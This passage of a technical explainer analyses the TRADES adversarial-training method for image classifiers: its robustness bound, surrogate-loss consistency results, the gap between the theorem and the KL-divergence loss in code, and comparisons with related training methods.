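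With the exponential loss, let $\eta = 0.8$ and $f = -0.01$. The classifier is wrong 80% of the time and the best one 20% of the time, so $\theta = 0.6$. The classifier's excess loss is about 0.206, which $\psi^{-1}$ converts to 0.608. With $\lambda = 0.00001$, the penalty is $\phi(10)$, or about 0.00005. The bound is therefore 0.608, and the true value is 0.6. Moving $f$ closer to zero, with a suitably smaller $\lambda$, would shrink the difference.

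This classifier has the same sign everywhere, so all of its robust error is natural error. The construction proves that $\psi^{-1}$ can't be replaced by a smaller function, which Bartlett and colleagues had already established for ordinary classification. It does not test the penalty term, which is close to zero here, so doubling the penalty would leave the example just as tight. "Tightest" therefore means that no bound of this form with a smaller first term holds for every distribution and every classifier. The theorem does not establish how closely the penalty follows the boundary error of a network that has a decision boundary.

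### The check on MNIST

Zhang and colleagues also measured both sides of the bound on a network. They used two digits from MNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten digits, with "1" as the negative class and "3" as the positive. They trained a small convolutional network with a single output to minimize the sum of the hinge loss and the penalty, against perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. A network trained in the ordinary way made no mistakes and had a hinge loss of zero, so they set both $R_{\text{nat}}^*$ and $R_\phi^*$ to zero, which makes the left side of the bound equal to the robust error.

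| $\lambda$ | Robust error | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0057 | 0.0124 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0059 | 0.0118 | 0.0059 |
| 4 | 0.0063 | 0.0131 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.0125 | 0.0059 |

They concluded from the small gaps that the bound is tight. But the gaps are small mainly because both sides are. In relative terms the bound is about twice the robust error, and more than 94% of it is the penalty term. A factor of two hardly matters when the robust error is 0.6%. For the 43% that TRADES reached on CIFAR-10, the same factor would give a bound of about 87%. (The theorem covers only two classes, so this is a comparison of scale and not a calculation of the CIFAR-10 bound.)

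The choice of task also removes most of the ways the bound could fail. The hinge loss has $\psi(\theta) = \theta$, so the square-root problem can't appear. The network makes very few mistakes on clean images, so dropping the "correctly classified" condition adds almost nothing. Some classifier gets nearly every image right even under attack, so it makes no difference whether the comparison is with the best natural error or the best robust error. A harder pair of classes and a logistic loss would have tested all of this. The figures are also somewhat uncertain, because a 20-step PGD attack only approximates the maximum in the penalty.

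### Comparing robust error with the best natural error

The left side of Theorem 3.1 is the gap between a classifier's robust error and the lowest possible *natural* error. On some problems, no classifier can close that gap. In Zhang and colleagues' toy example, where the labels alternate along a line in stretches of length $\epsilon$, the lowest natural error is 0 and the lowest robust error is 0.5. The right side of the bound is therefore at least 0.5 for every classifier, and a large value can result from either a poor classifier or a hard problem.

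The bound can also rank classifiers in the wrong order. With the hinge loss, this happens for two score functions on that example. The first is $+1$ or $-1$ according to the true label and has a robust error of 1. The second is $+1$ everywhere and has a robust error of 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$, the bound is 2 for the first and 1 for the second, which is the right order. With $\lambda = 100$, it is 1.01 for the first and 1.99 for the second, which is the wrong order. No error rate exceeds 1, and the bound is at least 1 for both classifiers at every $\lambda$, so it is always vacuous for them.

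The same thing happens for any bounded score function when $\lambda$ is large enough. The ratio $f(x')f(x)/\lambda$ goes to zero, the penalty goes to $\phi(0) \ge 1$, and the bound becomes vacuous whatever the data. In that limit the penalty is constant, so minimizing the sum is the same as minimizing the ordinary loss alone. The theorem holds for every $\lambda$, so it doesn't help in choosing one.

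Having an upper bound does not by itself set TRADES apart from standard adversarial training either. If $\phi$ never increases and $\phi(0) \ge 1$, the argument of step 5 gives

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) \le \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{X' \in \mathbb{B}(X,\epsilon)} \phi(f(X')Y)\right]$$

and the right side is the two-class objective of standard adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it might not be tight on complex problems.

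In one of Frank's examples, they are right. It has two groups of inputs more than $2\epsilon$ apart, and the label is "+" with probability 3/4 in one group and 1/4 in the other. The best classifier has a robust error of 0.25. With the exponential loss, its best scores are about $\pm 0.55$, and the simple bound above is 0.87. Theorem 3.1 subtracts the best possible surrogate loss, so the first term is zero, and with $\lambda = 0.05$ the bound is 0.252. The theorem's advantage is therefore greatest when noisy labels keep the surrogate loss high even for the best classifier.

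### Whether minimizing a surrogate minimizes robust error

An upper bound is a weaker guarantee than consistency. A surrogate is adversarially consistent if, for every data distribution, any sequence of classifiers that drives the surrogate to its lowest value also drives robust error to its lowest value. Most research on adversarial consistency concerns the objective of standard adversarial training, $\mathbb{E}[\max \phi(f(X')Y)]$, and the early results were largely negative.

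In *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) studied linear classifiers. If the weight vector has length 1, an attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon$ can lower $f(x)y$ by up to $\epsilon$, so an example is safe only if $f(x)y > \epsilon$. But when both labels are about equally likely, a convex loss is lowest on average for scores near zero, where the attacker succeeds. They proved that no convex loss is calibrated for robust error in this setting, although some are if the labels are predictable enough.

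Bao and colleagues also claimed that a calibrated loss would be consistent, but they withdrew the claim in a corrigendum after Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) gave a counterexample in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*. That paper also extended the negative result on convex losses to one-layer neural networks, including the case where the loss is the worst value over the attacker's region.

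Calibration is not enough because an attack connects neighbouring inputs. Without an attacker, a learner can choose the best score at each input separately. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, point out that a classifier under attack can still do as well at any single input by giving the same score throughout the region around it. But the regions around different inputs overlap, and the best score for one may be wrong for the next. They proved that no convex loss is consistent under attack, even if the classifier may be any function.

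Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, found the exact condition. A continuous, non-increasing loss that approaches zero is adversarially consistent if and only if

$$\inf_\alpha \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\phi(\alpha) + \phi(-\alpha)\right) < \phi(0)$$

The condition requires that, when the two labels are equally likely, a score of zero have a higher expected loss than some score away from zero. In the counterexample for losses that fail the condition, both classes are spread evenly over the same ball, and the attacker can move any point in it to any other. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of 0.5, the lowest possible. If the score is instead $1/n$ at the centre and $-1/n$ everywhere else, the attacker can always reach both signs, so the robust error is 1 for every $n$. Yet the surrogate loss is $\phi(-1/n)$,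 which approaches its lowest possible value, $\phi(0)$, as $n$ grows.

All four losses in Zhang and colleagues' table fail this condition. The hinge, exponential and logistic losses fail because they are convex. The sigmoid loss is not convex, but it fails because $\tfrac{1}{2}(\phi(\alpha) + \phi(-\alpha))$ equals $\phi(0) = 1$ for every $\alpha$. A sigmoid shifted to the right, so that its midpoint lies at a positive score, satisfies the condition. So does the ramp-shaped loss $\min(1, \max(1-\alpha/\rho, 0))$ with $\rho > 0$, which equals 1 for negative scores.

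The counterexample is an unusual distribution, however. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) shows that, for data with a probability density, these losses are consistent exactly when the most robust classifier is essentially unique. "Essentially" means that if two classifiers are both optimal, any relabelling of the region where they disagree gives another optimal one. Frank's later paper builds on this result. For two bell curves of equal width on a line, Frank finds that uniqueness fails once $\epsilon$ reaches half the distance between their centres.

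Frank then derived how fast robust error falls. Suppose that even after an optimal attack, every input has one label with a probability of at least $1/2 + a$. Then

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) - R_{\text{rob}}^* \le \frac{3+\sqrt{5}}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{\phi(0) - H(1/2 - a)} \cdot \left(\text{excess adversarial loss}\right)$$

where $R_{\text{rob}}^*$ is the lowest possible robust error. In the example with probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, the factor in front of the excess loss is about 5.2 for the hinge loss and 19.5 for the exponential. The result applies to convex losses and compares a classifier with the most robust one, which Theorem 3.1 does not do. Its weak point is the assumption about labels after the attack, because low label noise in the original data does not guarantee it.

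### Which of these results apply to TRADES

The theorems by Bao, Awasthi, Meunier, Frank and their co-authors do not cover the TRADES objective, so they do not show whether it is consistent. They concern losses in which the attacker maximizes $\phi(f(X')Y)$, which contains the true label $Y$. TRADES adds an ordinary loss on the clean input to the maximum of $\phi(f(X')f(X)/\lambda)$, which contains no label.

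Frank and Niles-Weed's counterexample can still be used to test the TRADES objective, which approaches $2\phi(0)$ along their sequence of scores. This limit is 2 for the losses in the table. With the hinge loss, a constant score of 1 gives a value below 2 for every $\lambda$, so the sequence no longer minimizes the objective, because the penalty is large for scores near zero. With the exponential loss, a score of $c$ contributes at least $\cosh(c) + e^{-c^2/\lambda}$ to the objective. If $\lambda \ge 2$, this is never less than 2, so the sequence minimizes the objective although its robust error stays at 1. The TRADES objective with the exponential loss is therefore inconsistent for $\lambda \ge 2$. For smaller values this counterexample fails, but that does not prove the objective is consistent, since another distribution might make it inconsistent.

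Mao and colleagues analysed the closest relative of TRADES for classification. Their loss adds to an ordinary loss on the clean input a multiple $\nu$ of the largest change that an attack can cause in the gaps between the true class's logit and the others. For rich enough families of classifiers, their guarantee takes the form

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) - R_{\text{rob}}^* \le c\left(R_{\text{smooth}}(f) - R_{\text{margin}}^*\right)$$

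where $R_{\text{smooth}}$ is the average of this loss and $c$ is a constant. The comparison on the left is the right one, with the best robust error. On the right, however, $R_{\text{margin}}^*$ is the lowest value of a different and smaller loss. Even a perfect minimizer of $R_{\text{smooth}}$ may leave the right side well above zero, so this is not consistency in the usual sense. Nor does it carry over to TRADES, which penalizes changes in a different way.

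In Mao and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, their loss gave higher clean accuracy than TRADES and at least 0.6 points higher accuracy under AutoAttack for three network sizes. The guarantee doesn't explain this gain, because it requires $\nu \ge \sqrt{K-1}/\rho$ for $K$ classes and they trained with $\nu = 1$. With their setting of $\rho = 1$, CIFAR-10 requires $\nu \ge 3$. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) restates the theory and the comparison with TRADES.

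Peng and Yang's regression result concerns the TRADES form itself. Their lower and upper bounds on the adversarial risk differ by a factor of ten, so the function that minimizes the objective has at most ten times the lowest possible adversarial risk. This guarantee is useful when that lowest risk is close to zero, but weak otherwise. The result does not extend to classification.

Theorem 3.1 gives a complete guarantee for classification when the true label is certain for every input and the two classes lie more than $2\epsilon$ apart. A classifier can then have large scores of the correct sign everywhere an attacker can move an input, so if the loss approaches zero as these scores grow, both terms of the TRADES objective can be made arbitrarily small. Any sequence of classifiers that drives the objective to zero also drives the right side of the bound, and therefore the robust error, to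 zero. Frank proved the corresponding result for standard adversarial training, so the theory gives no reason to prefer either method in this case.

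## From the bound to the KL-divergence loss and the training algorithm

The right side of Theorem 3.1 adds the converted excess loss, $\psi^{-1}(R_\phi(f) - R_\phi^*)$, to a penalty on $\phi(f(X')f(X)/\lambda)$. In practice, TRADES trains a network to minimize a different expression:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathrm{CE}(x, y) + \beta \max_{x' \in \mathbb{B}(x,\epsilon)} \mathrm{KL}\left(p(x) \,\|\, p(x')\right)\right]$$

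Here $p(x)$ and $p(x')$ are the network's class probabilities for the clean and the attacked image, and the weight $\beta$ corresponds to $1/\lambda$. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, still uses the loss in this form, with $\beta = 6$ and ten PGD steps.

### Four changes between the theorem and the code

1. Zhang and colleagues drop $\psi^{-1}$ to keep the implementation simple, and rely on $\lambda$ to make up for it. The constant $R_\phi^*$ can then go too, since it has no influence on which network minimizes the sum. The theorem covers this step for the hinge and sigmoid losses, where $\psi^{-1}$ changes nothing. It doesn't cover it for the logistic loss, where an excess loss of 0.02 is compatible with an excess error of 0.17 but now adds only 0.02 to the sum.
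2. Two classes become many. A network with ten logits has no single score whose sign gives the class, so a multi-class loss such as cross-entropy replaces $\phi$. In the first term it compares the clean prediction with the label, and in the second it compares the two predictions with each other. The theorem is silent on this, and Zhang and colleagues call the extension a heuristic.
3. The parameter $\lambda$ moves from inside the loss to a multiplier $1/\lambda$ in front of it. Inside the loss, $\lambda$ can't change the sign of the product, so a changed prediction always costs at least $\phi(0) \ge 1$. As a multiplier it scales the cost itself. With $\lambda = 10$, a changed prediction may cost as little as 0.1, and the sum may no longer be an upper bound. A multiplier of 1 or more only loosens the bound, so the usual weights of 1 and 6 are safe in this respect.
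4. Cross-entropy between the two predictions, which the paper gives as its example, becomes KL divergence in the released code. The theorem doesn't cover this either.

The fourth change looks like a detail, because the two quantities differ by a single term. Writing $p$ for the clean prediction and $q$ for the attacked one,

$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

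The entropy $H(p)$ measures how spread out the clean prediction is. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. During the attack the clean image and the weights stay fixed, so $H(p)$ is constant. Both versions of the loss therefore give the attacker the same gradient.

The paper's loss and the code's loss give different weight updates, because changing the weights changes $H(p)$. The paper's loss contains the term $H(p)/\lambda$, which rewards confident predictions on clean images, and the code omits this term. For the earlier example of a cat photograph with clean probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and attacked probabilities (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the cross-entropy between the predictions is 1.010, of which 0.802 is entropy and 0.208 is KL divergence.

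The theorem's penalty also rewards confidence. If a two-class network gives an input a score of 0.1 and no permitted change alters this score, the theorem's penalty with the logistic loss and $\lambda = 1$ is 0.99, close to its value for an input on the boundary. The cross-entropy between the two identical predictions is also close to 1 with a base-2 logarithm, but the KL divergence is zero. The code therefore penalizes only changes in the prediction, whereas the theorem also penalizes small scores.

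Indirect evidence suggests that dropping the entropy term does no harm. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2022) went further in *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness* and added a term that rewards high entropy. On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer residual network, this gave better robustness under AutoAttack than TRADES alone.

### What remains of the guarantee

A cruder upper bound still holds after the first three changes. A misclassified image has $p_y \le 1/2$, so its cross-entropy is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The cross-entropy between two predictions with different top classes is also at least $\ln 2$, for any number of classes. Therefore, if $1/\lambda$ is at least 1 and the attack finds the true maximum, robust error is at most the average loss divided by $\ln 2$.

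The KL term alone does not bound boundary error. If the clean probabilities are (0.51, 0.49) and the attacked ones are (0.49, 0.51), the prediction flips but the KL divergence is only 0.0008. Adding the cross-entropy term gives a bound on robust error, because a clean prediction this close to a tie has a high cross-entropy with the label. With $\beta = 6$, the lowest possible loss under a successful attack is $0.558 + 6 \times 0.0105$, or about 0.62. This occurs when the true class has a clean probability of about 0.57 and the attack brings it down to a tie with one other class. Robust error is therefore at most the average loss divided by 0.62.

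Standard adversarial training has a guarantee of the same kind, with 0.69 in place of 0.62. Theorem 3.1 is stronger than this guarantee because it subtracts the best possible surrogate loss, but that subtraction does not carry over to the loss that networks are trained on.

Awasthi, Mao and colleagues proved in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) that minimizing the TRADES loss within a given family of classifiers can fail to minimize robust error within that family, even when a classifier in the family can solve the problem perfectly. Their proof concerns the version of the loss that uses cross-entropy between the predictions. It is compatible with the earlier guarantee for well-separated classes because that guarantee allows the classifier to be any function.

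### The training algorithm

Algorithm 1 in Zhang and colleagues' paper trains the network as follows:

1. Start from random weights or from a pre-trained network.
2. Read a batch of $m$ images with their labels.
3. Copy each image $x$ and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every pixel value. This is the starting point $x'$.
4. Run $K$ steps of PGD from $x'$ with step size $\eta_1$ and budget $\epsilon$, using the loss between $p(x)$ and $p(x')$.
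5. Average the full loss over the batch, with the attacked images held fixed, and move the weights against its gradient with learning rate $\eta_2$.
6. Return to step 2 until training has converged.

For their main CIFAR-10 network, Zhang and colleagues used batches of 128 images, a budget of 0.031, ten attack steps of 0.007, a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 passes through the data. Five steps of 0.007 can move a pixel value from the original to the edge of the budget, so ten steps leave room to change direction. Implementations also clip pixel values to the valid range, a step that the printed algorithm omits.

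Step 4 differs from the PGD of standard adversarial training in its loss, which does not use the label. *Torchattacks* (2020) describes a software library that offers this attack separately, under the name TPGD. The library's TPGD accepts labels as an optional input, for consistency with the other attacks, but ignores them.

Step 5 also differs because it updates the weights on both the clean and the attacked images, as *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) points out. The attack takes most of the computation in both methods. Ten attack steps require ten extra gradient computations per batch, which is why Zhang and colleagues describe adversarial training as typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

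Switching from ordinary training to TRADES requires only a small code change. According to the README in Zhang and colleagues' repository, users replace the call to the cross-entropy function with a call to `trades_loss` and choose $\beta$ between 1 and 10.

### Why the attack starts from noise

Standard adversarial training can start its attack at the clean image because the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the label, which is nonzero unless the prediction is already perfect. For the KL term, the corresponding gradient is $q - p$, the attacked probabilities minus the clean ones. At $x' = x$ the two are equal, so the KL term that the attack tries to maximize is at its global minimum. The gradient is therefore zero, and an attack that started at the clean image would never move.

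How the KL divergence behaves close to the clean image explains why so little noise is enough. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(p(x) \,\|\, p(x+\delta)\right) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F(x)\,\delta$$

where $F(x)$ is the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly the class probabilities respond to each direction of change in the input. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, derive this approximation and build an attack on it. Doubling a small perturbation quadruples the divergence, and the gradient is approximately $F(x)\delta$, which is proportional to the perturbation. Noise of size 0.001 therefore gives a very small gradient, but PGD uses only its sign and takes a full step of 0.007 anyway.

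Multiplying random noise by $F(x)$ also makes its direction useful. With $K$ classes, the matrix has at most $K - 1$ independent eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues, because the class probabilities must add up to one. On CIFAR-10, the gradient at the noisy starting point is therefore a combination of at most nine directions in a 3072-dimensional input space. Wei and colleagues show that, among small perturbations of a given Euclidean length, the one along the matrix's leading eigenvector changes the prediction most. Their attack computes that eigenvector and takes one step using the signs of its entries.

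The noise can also make the attack increase the network's confidence in the correct class. Take a two-class network whose score changes linearly within the budget, and an image whose true class has a probability of 0.7. The gradient points in whichever direction the noise moved the score, so PGD keeps moving it that way. Suppose the attacker can shift the score by 1.35 either way. Lowering it brings the probability to 0.38 and flips the prediction, with a KL divergence of 0.21, while raising it brings the probability to 0.90, with a divergence of 0.15. An attack that uses the label would lower the score every time. Networks with ten classes and curved scores offer other routes, so this simple model doesn't tell us how often PGD moves in the wrong direction in practice.

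### The loss on two photographs

The table compares the earlier cat photograph with a second one that the network misclassifies even without an attack. The classes are cat, dog and frog, and the true label for both photographs is "cat".

| | First photograph | Second photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Clean probabilities | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) |
| Attacked probabilities | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) |
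| Cross-entropy on the clean image | 0.357 | 1.204 |
| KL term | 0.208 | 0.029 |
| TRADES loss with $\beta = 6$ | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| Standard adversarial loss | 0.92 | 1.61 |

Standard adversarial training has the higher loss on the second photograph, where the attacked prediction is further from the label, but TRADES has the higher loss on the first, because the attack changes that prediction more. In the TRADES loss, only the clean cross-entropy term penalizes the mistake on the second photograph.

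The gradients show what training does about each photograph. For the attacked image, a gradient step on the KL term changes the logits in proportion to $p - q$, so it pulls the attacked prediction towards the clean one. For the clean image, the gradient with respect to logit $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}{\partial z_i} = p_i\left(\log\frac{p_i}{q_i} - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\right)$$

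and a step against it pulls the clean prediction towards the attacked one. The next table gives the direction and strength of each push on the logits, with $\beta = 6$. A positive number raises the logit.

| | Cat | Dog | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| First photograph, clean: cross-entropy | +0.30 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| First photograph, clean: KL term | −1.47 | +1.35 | +0.13 |
| First photograph, attacked: KL term | +1.80 | −1.80 | 0.00 |
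| Second photograph, clean: cross-entropy | +0.70 | −0.60 | −0.10 |
| Second photograph, clean: KL term | −0.68 | +0.66 | +0.02 |
| Second photograph, attacked: KL term | +0.60 | −0.60 | 0.00 |

On the first photograph, the KL term outweighs the cross-entropy, and the combined push on the clean image lowers the logit for "cat" by 1.17 units. TRADES thus reduces the network's confidence in a correct answer because an attack can overturn it. This would happen at any $\beta$ above about 1.2. Replacing the KL term with cross-entropy between the predictions, as in the paper's version of the loss, would make the combined push raise the logit by 0.70 at the same weight.

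These figures assume the network can adjust its answers to the clean and attacked images separately. It can't fully do this, because the same weights produce both answers and the images are nearly identical. If a weight affects the "cat" logit equally for both images, the pushes add up to +0.63, which is still towards the right answer.

On the clean version of the second photograph, the cross-entropy raises the logit for "cat" by 0.70 and the KL term lowers it by 0.68, so the wrong prediction barely improves. The KL term also pushes the attacked image's prediction towards "cat", but only towards the clean prediction's probability of 0.3. Standard adversarial training uses the label as the target, so it would raise the attacked image's "cat" logit by 0.80.

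Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022), in *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend*, object that TRADES and similar methods align the attacked prediction with the clean one even when the clean one is wrong, which gives the network the wrong guidance. They split test images into two halves by how well an adversarially trained network classified them, and found that accuracy fell faster on the harder half as the attack grew stronger. This fits the objection but doesn't prove it, because images close to a decision boundary are both harder to classify and easier to attack under any training method. To fix the problem, they perturb the clean image in the direction that lowers its loss and use the prediction on the perturbed image as the target, since that prediction is more likely to be right.

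The KL term can also penalize harmless changes. If an attack shifts the probabilities from (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the network still predicts "cat" with the same confidence, so the attack has failed. But the KL divergence is 0.42, twice as large as for the attack that changed the prediction for the first photograph from "cat" to "dog".

### Swapping the two predictions

Zhang and colleagues remark that the two predictions in the second term can be swapped. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes the TRADES penalty in this reversed form, $\mathrm{KL}(p(x') \,\|\, p(x))$. For the first photograph, the swap changes the value only slightly, from 0.208 to 0.234. For small perturbations, the two forms are almost equal because they have the same quadratic approximation. The reversed term needs a noisy start for the same reason as the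 original.

The two forms give very different values when one prediction is confident and the other isn't. Suppose a two-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.999 on the clean image and an attack reduces this to 0.5. The usual form gives 0.69 and the reversed form gives 2.76. The reversed penalty is larger because the attacked prediction assigns a probability of 0.5 to a class that has a probability of only 0.001 in the clean prediction. Reversing the arguments therefore discourages confident clean predictions more strongly when an attack can make them uncertain.

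Reversing the divergence also swaps the gradients. The gradient for the clean logits becomes the difference between the two sets of probabilities, and the gradient for the attacked logits becomes the expression with logarithms. In the two-class example, the gradient for each clean logit has magnitude 0.499 in the reversed form and 0.007 in the usual one.

*Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, a paper from 2025, explains this imbalance. *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2025) proves that, for the purpose of training, the KL loss is equivalent to a weighted squared error plus a cross-entropy with soft labels, that is, with probabilities as targets. The cross-entropy part acts on the attacked prediction, with the clean probabilities as fixed targets, and gives the push $p - q$. The squared-error part acts on the clean prediction. It comes from rewriting the gradient above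 in terms of gaps between logits:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}{\partial z_i} = \sum_k p_i p_k \left[(z_i - z_k) - (z'_i - z'_k)\right]$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the clean and attacked logits. This is the gradient of a squared difference between the logit gaps for the two images, in which each pair of classes has the weight $p_i p_k$. For the first photograph, the gap between "cat" and "dog" is 1.25 on the clean image and −0.22 on the attacked one. The difference of 1.48, times the weight of $0.7 \times 0.2$, gives 0.207. The pair "cat" and "frog" adds 0.039, and the total of 0.246 is the push of 1.47 in the table before multiplication by 6.

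When the clean prediction is very confident, every product $p_i p_k$ is close to zero, so the squared-error part has almost no effect, however large the difference between the gaps. In the two-class example, the weight is only 0.001. As clean predictions become more confident during training, the KL term therefore acts increasingly on the attacked prediction alone.

The squared-error part disappears if the first prediction is held fixed. This happens in knowledge distillation, where a small network learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one that no longer changes. The 2025 paper modifies the loss so that the squared error remains in this case, and replaces the weights with smoother ones.

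### Whether the loss is easier to minimize than the standard one

Wu and colleagues compare TRADES with standard adversarial training using Bregman divergences. For a convex function, the Bregman divergence of $p$ from $q$ is the height of the function at $p$ above its tangent at $q$. For negative entropy, this is $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$. Since a label has zero entropy, the cross-entropy of a prediction equals the KL divergence from the label to the prediction. Standard adversarial training minimizes the divergence from the label to the attacked prediction, while TRADES uses two divergences, one from the label to the clean prediction and one from the clean prediction to the attacked prediction.

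Their first lemma states that the split lowers the total:

$$\mathrm{KL}(y \,\|\, q) \ge \mathrm{KL}(y \,\|\, p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

if the clean prediction $p$ lies on the straight line between the label $y$ and the attacked prediction $q$. With two classes, this is the case whenever the attack lowers the probability of the true class. The right side is the TRADES loss with $\beta = 1$, so it is no higher than the standard loss for the same attacked image. Wu and colleagues conclude that TRADES is easier to optimize and that this is why it tolerates weights above 1.

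Subtracting one side from the other gives the exact condition. The inequality holds if and only if

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \le \log\frac{p_y}{q_y}$$

The first photograph satisfies the condition, since 0.208 is less than 0.560, although its clean prediction isn't on the required line. With $\beta = 1$, its TRADES loss is 0.57 and its standard loss is 0.92. The attack that exchanged "dog" and "frog" violates the condition because $p_y$ and $q_y$ are equal. In that example, the TRADES loss is 1.11 and the standard loss is 0.69. An attack that raises the probability of the true class, as in the example of the unlucky random start, also violates the condition.

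The weight matters just as much. At $\beta = 6$ the TRADES loss on the first photograph is 1.61, well above the standard loss, and the two are equal at a weight of about 2.7. Even where the inequality holds, a lower loss at one point doesn't imply that gradient descent will make faster progress from there, because the lemma doesn't cover the slope of the loss.

Experiments give better evidence on this question. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) replaced the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and trained a WideResNet-28-10. A network can fit such labels only by memorizing every image. TRADES with $\beta = 6$ still reached nearly 100% training accuracy on clean images and under a ten-step PGD attack. Standard adversarial training failed to converge, and changing the architecture, the optimizer, the number of attack steps or the perturbation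 budget did not help. With the true labels, both methods reached almost 100% training accuracy.

Dong and colleagues traced the difference to the gradients. At the start of training, the gradient of the KL term was much smaller than that of the clean cross-entropy, as expected, because an untrained network gives almost the same output for any two similar images. For about the first 25 passes through the data, accuracy on the clean training images rose while accuracy under attack did not. The KL term dominated training later.

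Standard adversarial training has no such first phase. When Dong and colleagues moved the weights of an untrained network slightly in a random direction, the gradient of its loss changed abruptly, while the gradient of the TRADES loss changed smoothly. They then added the clean cross-entropy to the standard adversarial loss and gradually shifted the emphasis towards the attacked images, which allowed standard adversarial training to fit the random labels too. The advantage of TRADES in this experiment therefore seems to come from its clean term and from learning clean images before attacked ones, and the KL divergence may not be needed.

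### Stability training and virtual adversarial training

Earlier methods used similar two-term losses. In 2016 Stephan Zheng and colleagues proposed stability training, which adds to the ordinary loss a penalty on the difference between the predictions for an image and for a noisy copy. They aimed to make networks less sensitive to harmless distortions such as image compression. Stability training creates the copy by adding random Gaussian noise, whereas TRADES searches for the worst permitted change.

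Zhang and colleagues implemented stability training, which perturbs inputs with random noise, on CIFAR-10 to measure how much the search for adversarial examples contributes to robustness. The network scored 94.64% on clean images and 0.15% under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.031. TRADES, which uses essentially the same loss but replaces the noise with an attack, scored 56.61% under the same PGD attack. In thousands of dimensions, random noise hardly ever points in one of the few directions that change the prediction, so a network can be stable against noise and still have no adversarial robustness.

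Virtual adversarial training, which Takeru Miyato and colleagues developed for learning from few labels, comes closer. It already adds to the cross-entropy a penalty on the KL divergence between the network's predictions on an image and on an adversarially perturbed copy. It is called "virtual" because the network's own prediction takes the place of the missing label.

The search for the perturbation also starts from random noise, because the gradient is zero at the clean image. It computes the gradient of the KL divergence at a slightly shifted image, rescales it to the full $\ell_2$ budget, and usually stops after this one step. The gradient is approximately $F(x)\delta$, so repeating the step would turn the noise towards the leading eigenvector of the Fisher matrix $F(x)$. The first step of the TRADES attack is nearly the same, but it keeps only the gradient's signs.

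TRADES differs from virtual adversarial training in its purpose and in two details of training. First, its attack takes ten steps within an $\ell_\infty$ budget, which makes it much stronger. Second, the gradient in TRADES flows into both the clean and the adversarial predictions. Virtual adversarial training treats the clean prediction as a fixed target, so its penalty is only the cross-entropy part and never directly lowers the confidence of the clean prediction.

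Zhang and colleagues distinguish their method from these predecessors mainly by its theory, because the earlier penalties had no bound on robust error. They make the same point about adversarial logit pairing, which similarly penalizes the distance between logits. But the bound applies to the two-class objective, not to the loss in the code. The formula for that loss is much closer to the one in virtual adversarial training than to the right side of Theorem 3.1.

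### Training on images without labels

Zhang and colleagues point out that, because the second term needs no label, TRADES is easy to extend to semi-supervised learning, in which only some of the training images have labels. With $n$ labelled images and $m$ unlabelled ones, the training loss becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{CE}(x_i, y_i) + \frac{\beta}{n+m}\sum_{i=1}^{n+m} \max_{x' \in \mathbb{B}(x_i,\epsilon)} \mathrm{KL}\left(p(x_i) \,\|\, p(x')\right)$$

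The second sum estimates an average over the distribution of images and does not use labels, so adding unlabelled images makes the estimate more accurate. For a fixed network, ten unlabelled images for every labelled one would reduce its sampling error by a factor of about 3.3. The loss of standard adversarial training cannot use unlabelled images in this way, because every term contains a label.

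The extra images must come from roughly the same distribution as the labelled ones, or the average will describe the wrong data. Without labels, they also can't correct wrong predictions. If the second photograph above had no label, the +0.70 push towards "cat" would disappear, leaving only the KL term, which draws the two wrong predictions together.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* avoids this by first training an ordinary network on the labelled images. That network's predictions serve as labels for the unlabelled images in the first term. They also replace the clean prediction in the KL term, so the prediction on the attacked image has to match the ordinary network's. Both terms now train the model towards the ordinary network's prediction, which helps when that network recognizes an unlabelled cat and hurts when it mistakes the cat for a dog.

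## The weight beta and the instability of training when it is small

In the TRADES loss, $\beta$ multiplies the KL term, so a larger $\beta$ puts more emphasis on stable predictions relative to correct ones. Zhang and colleagues write this multiplier as $1/\lambda$ in their paper and as $\beta$ in their code.

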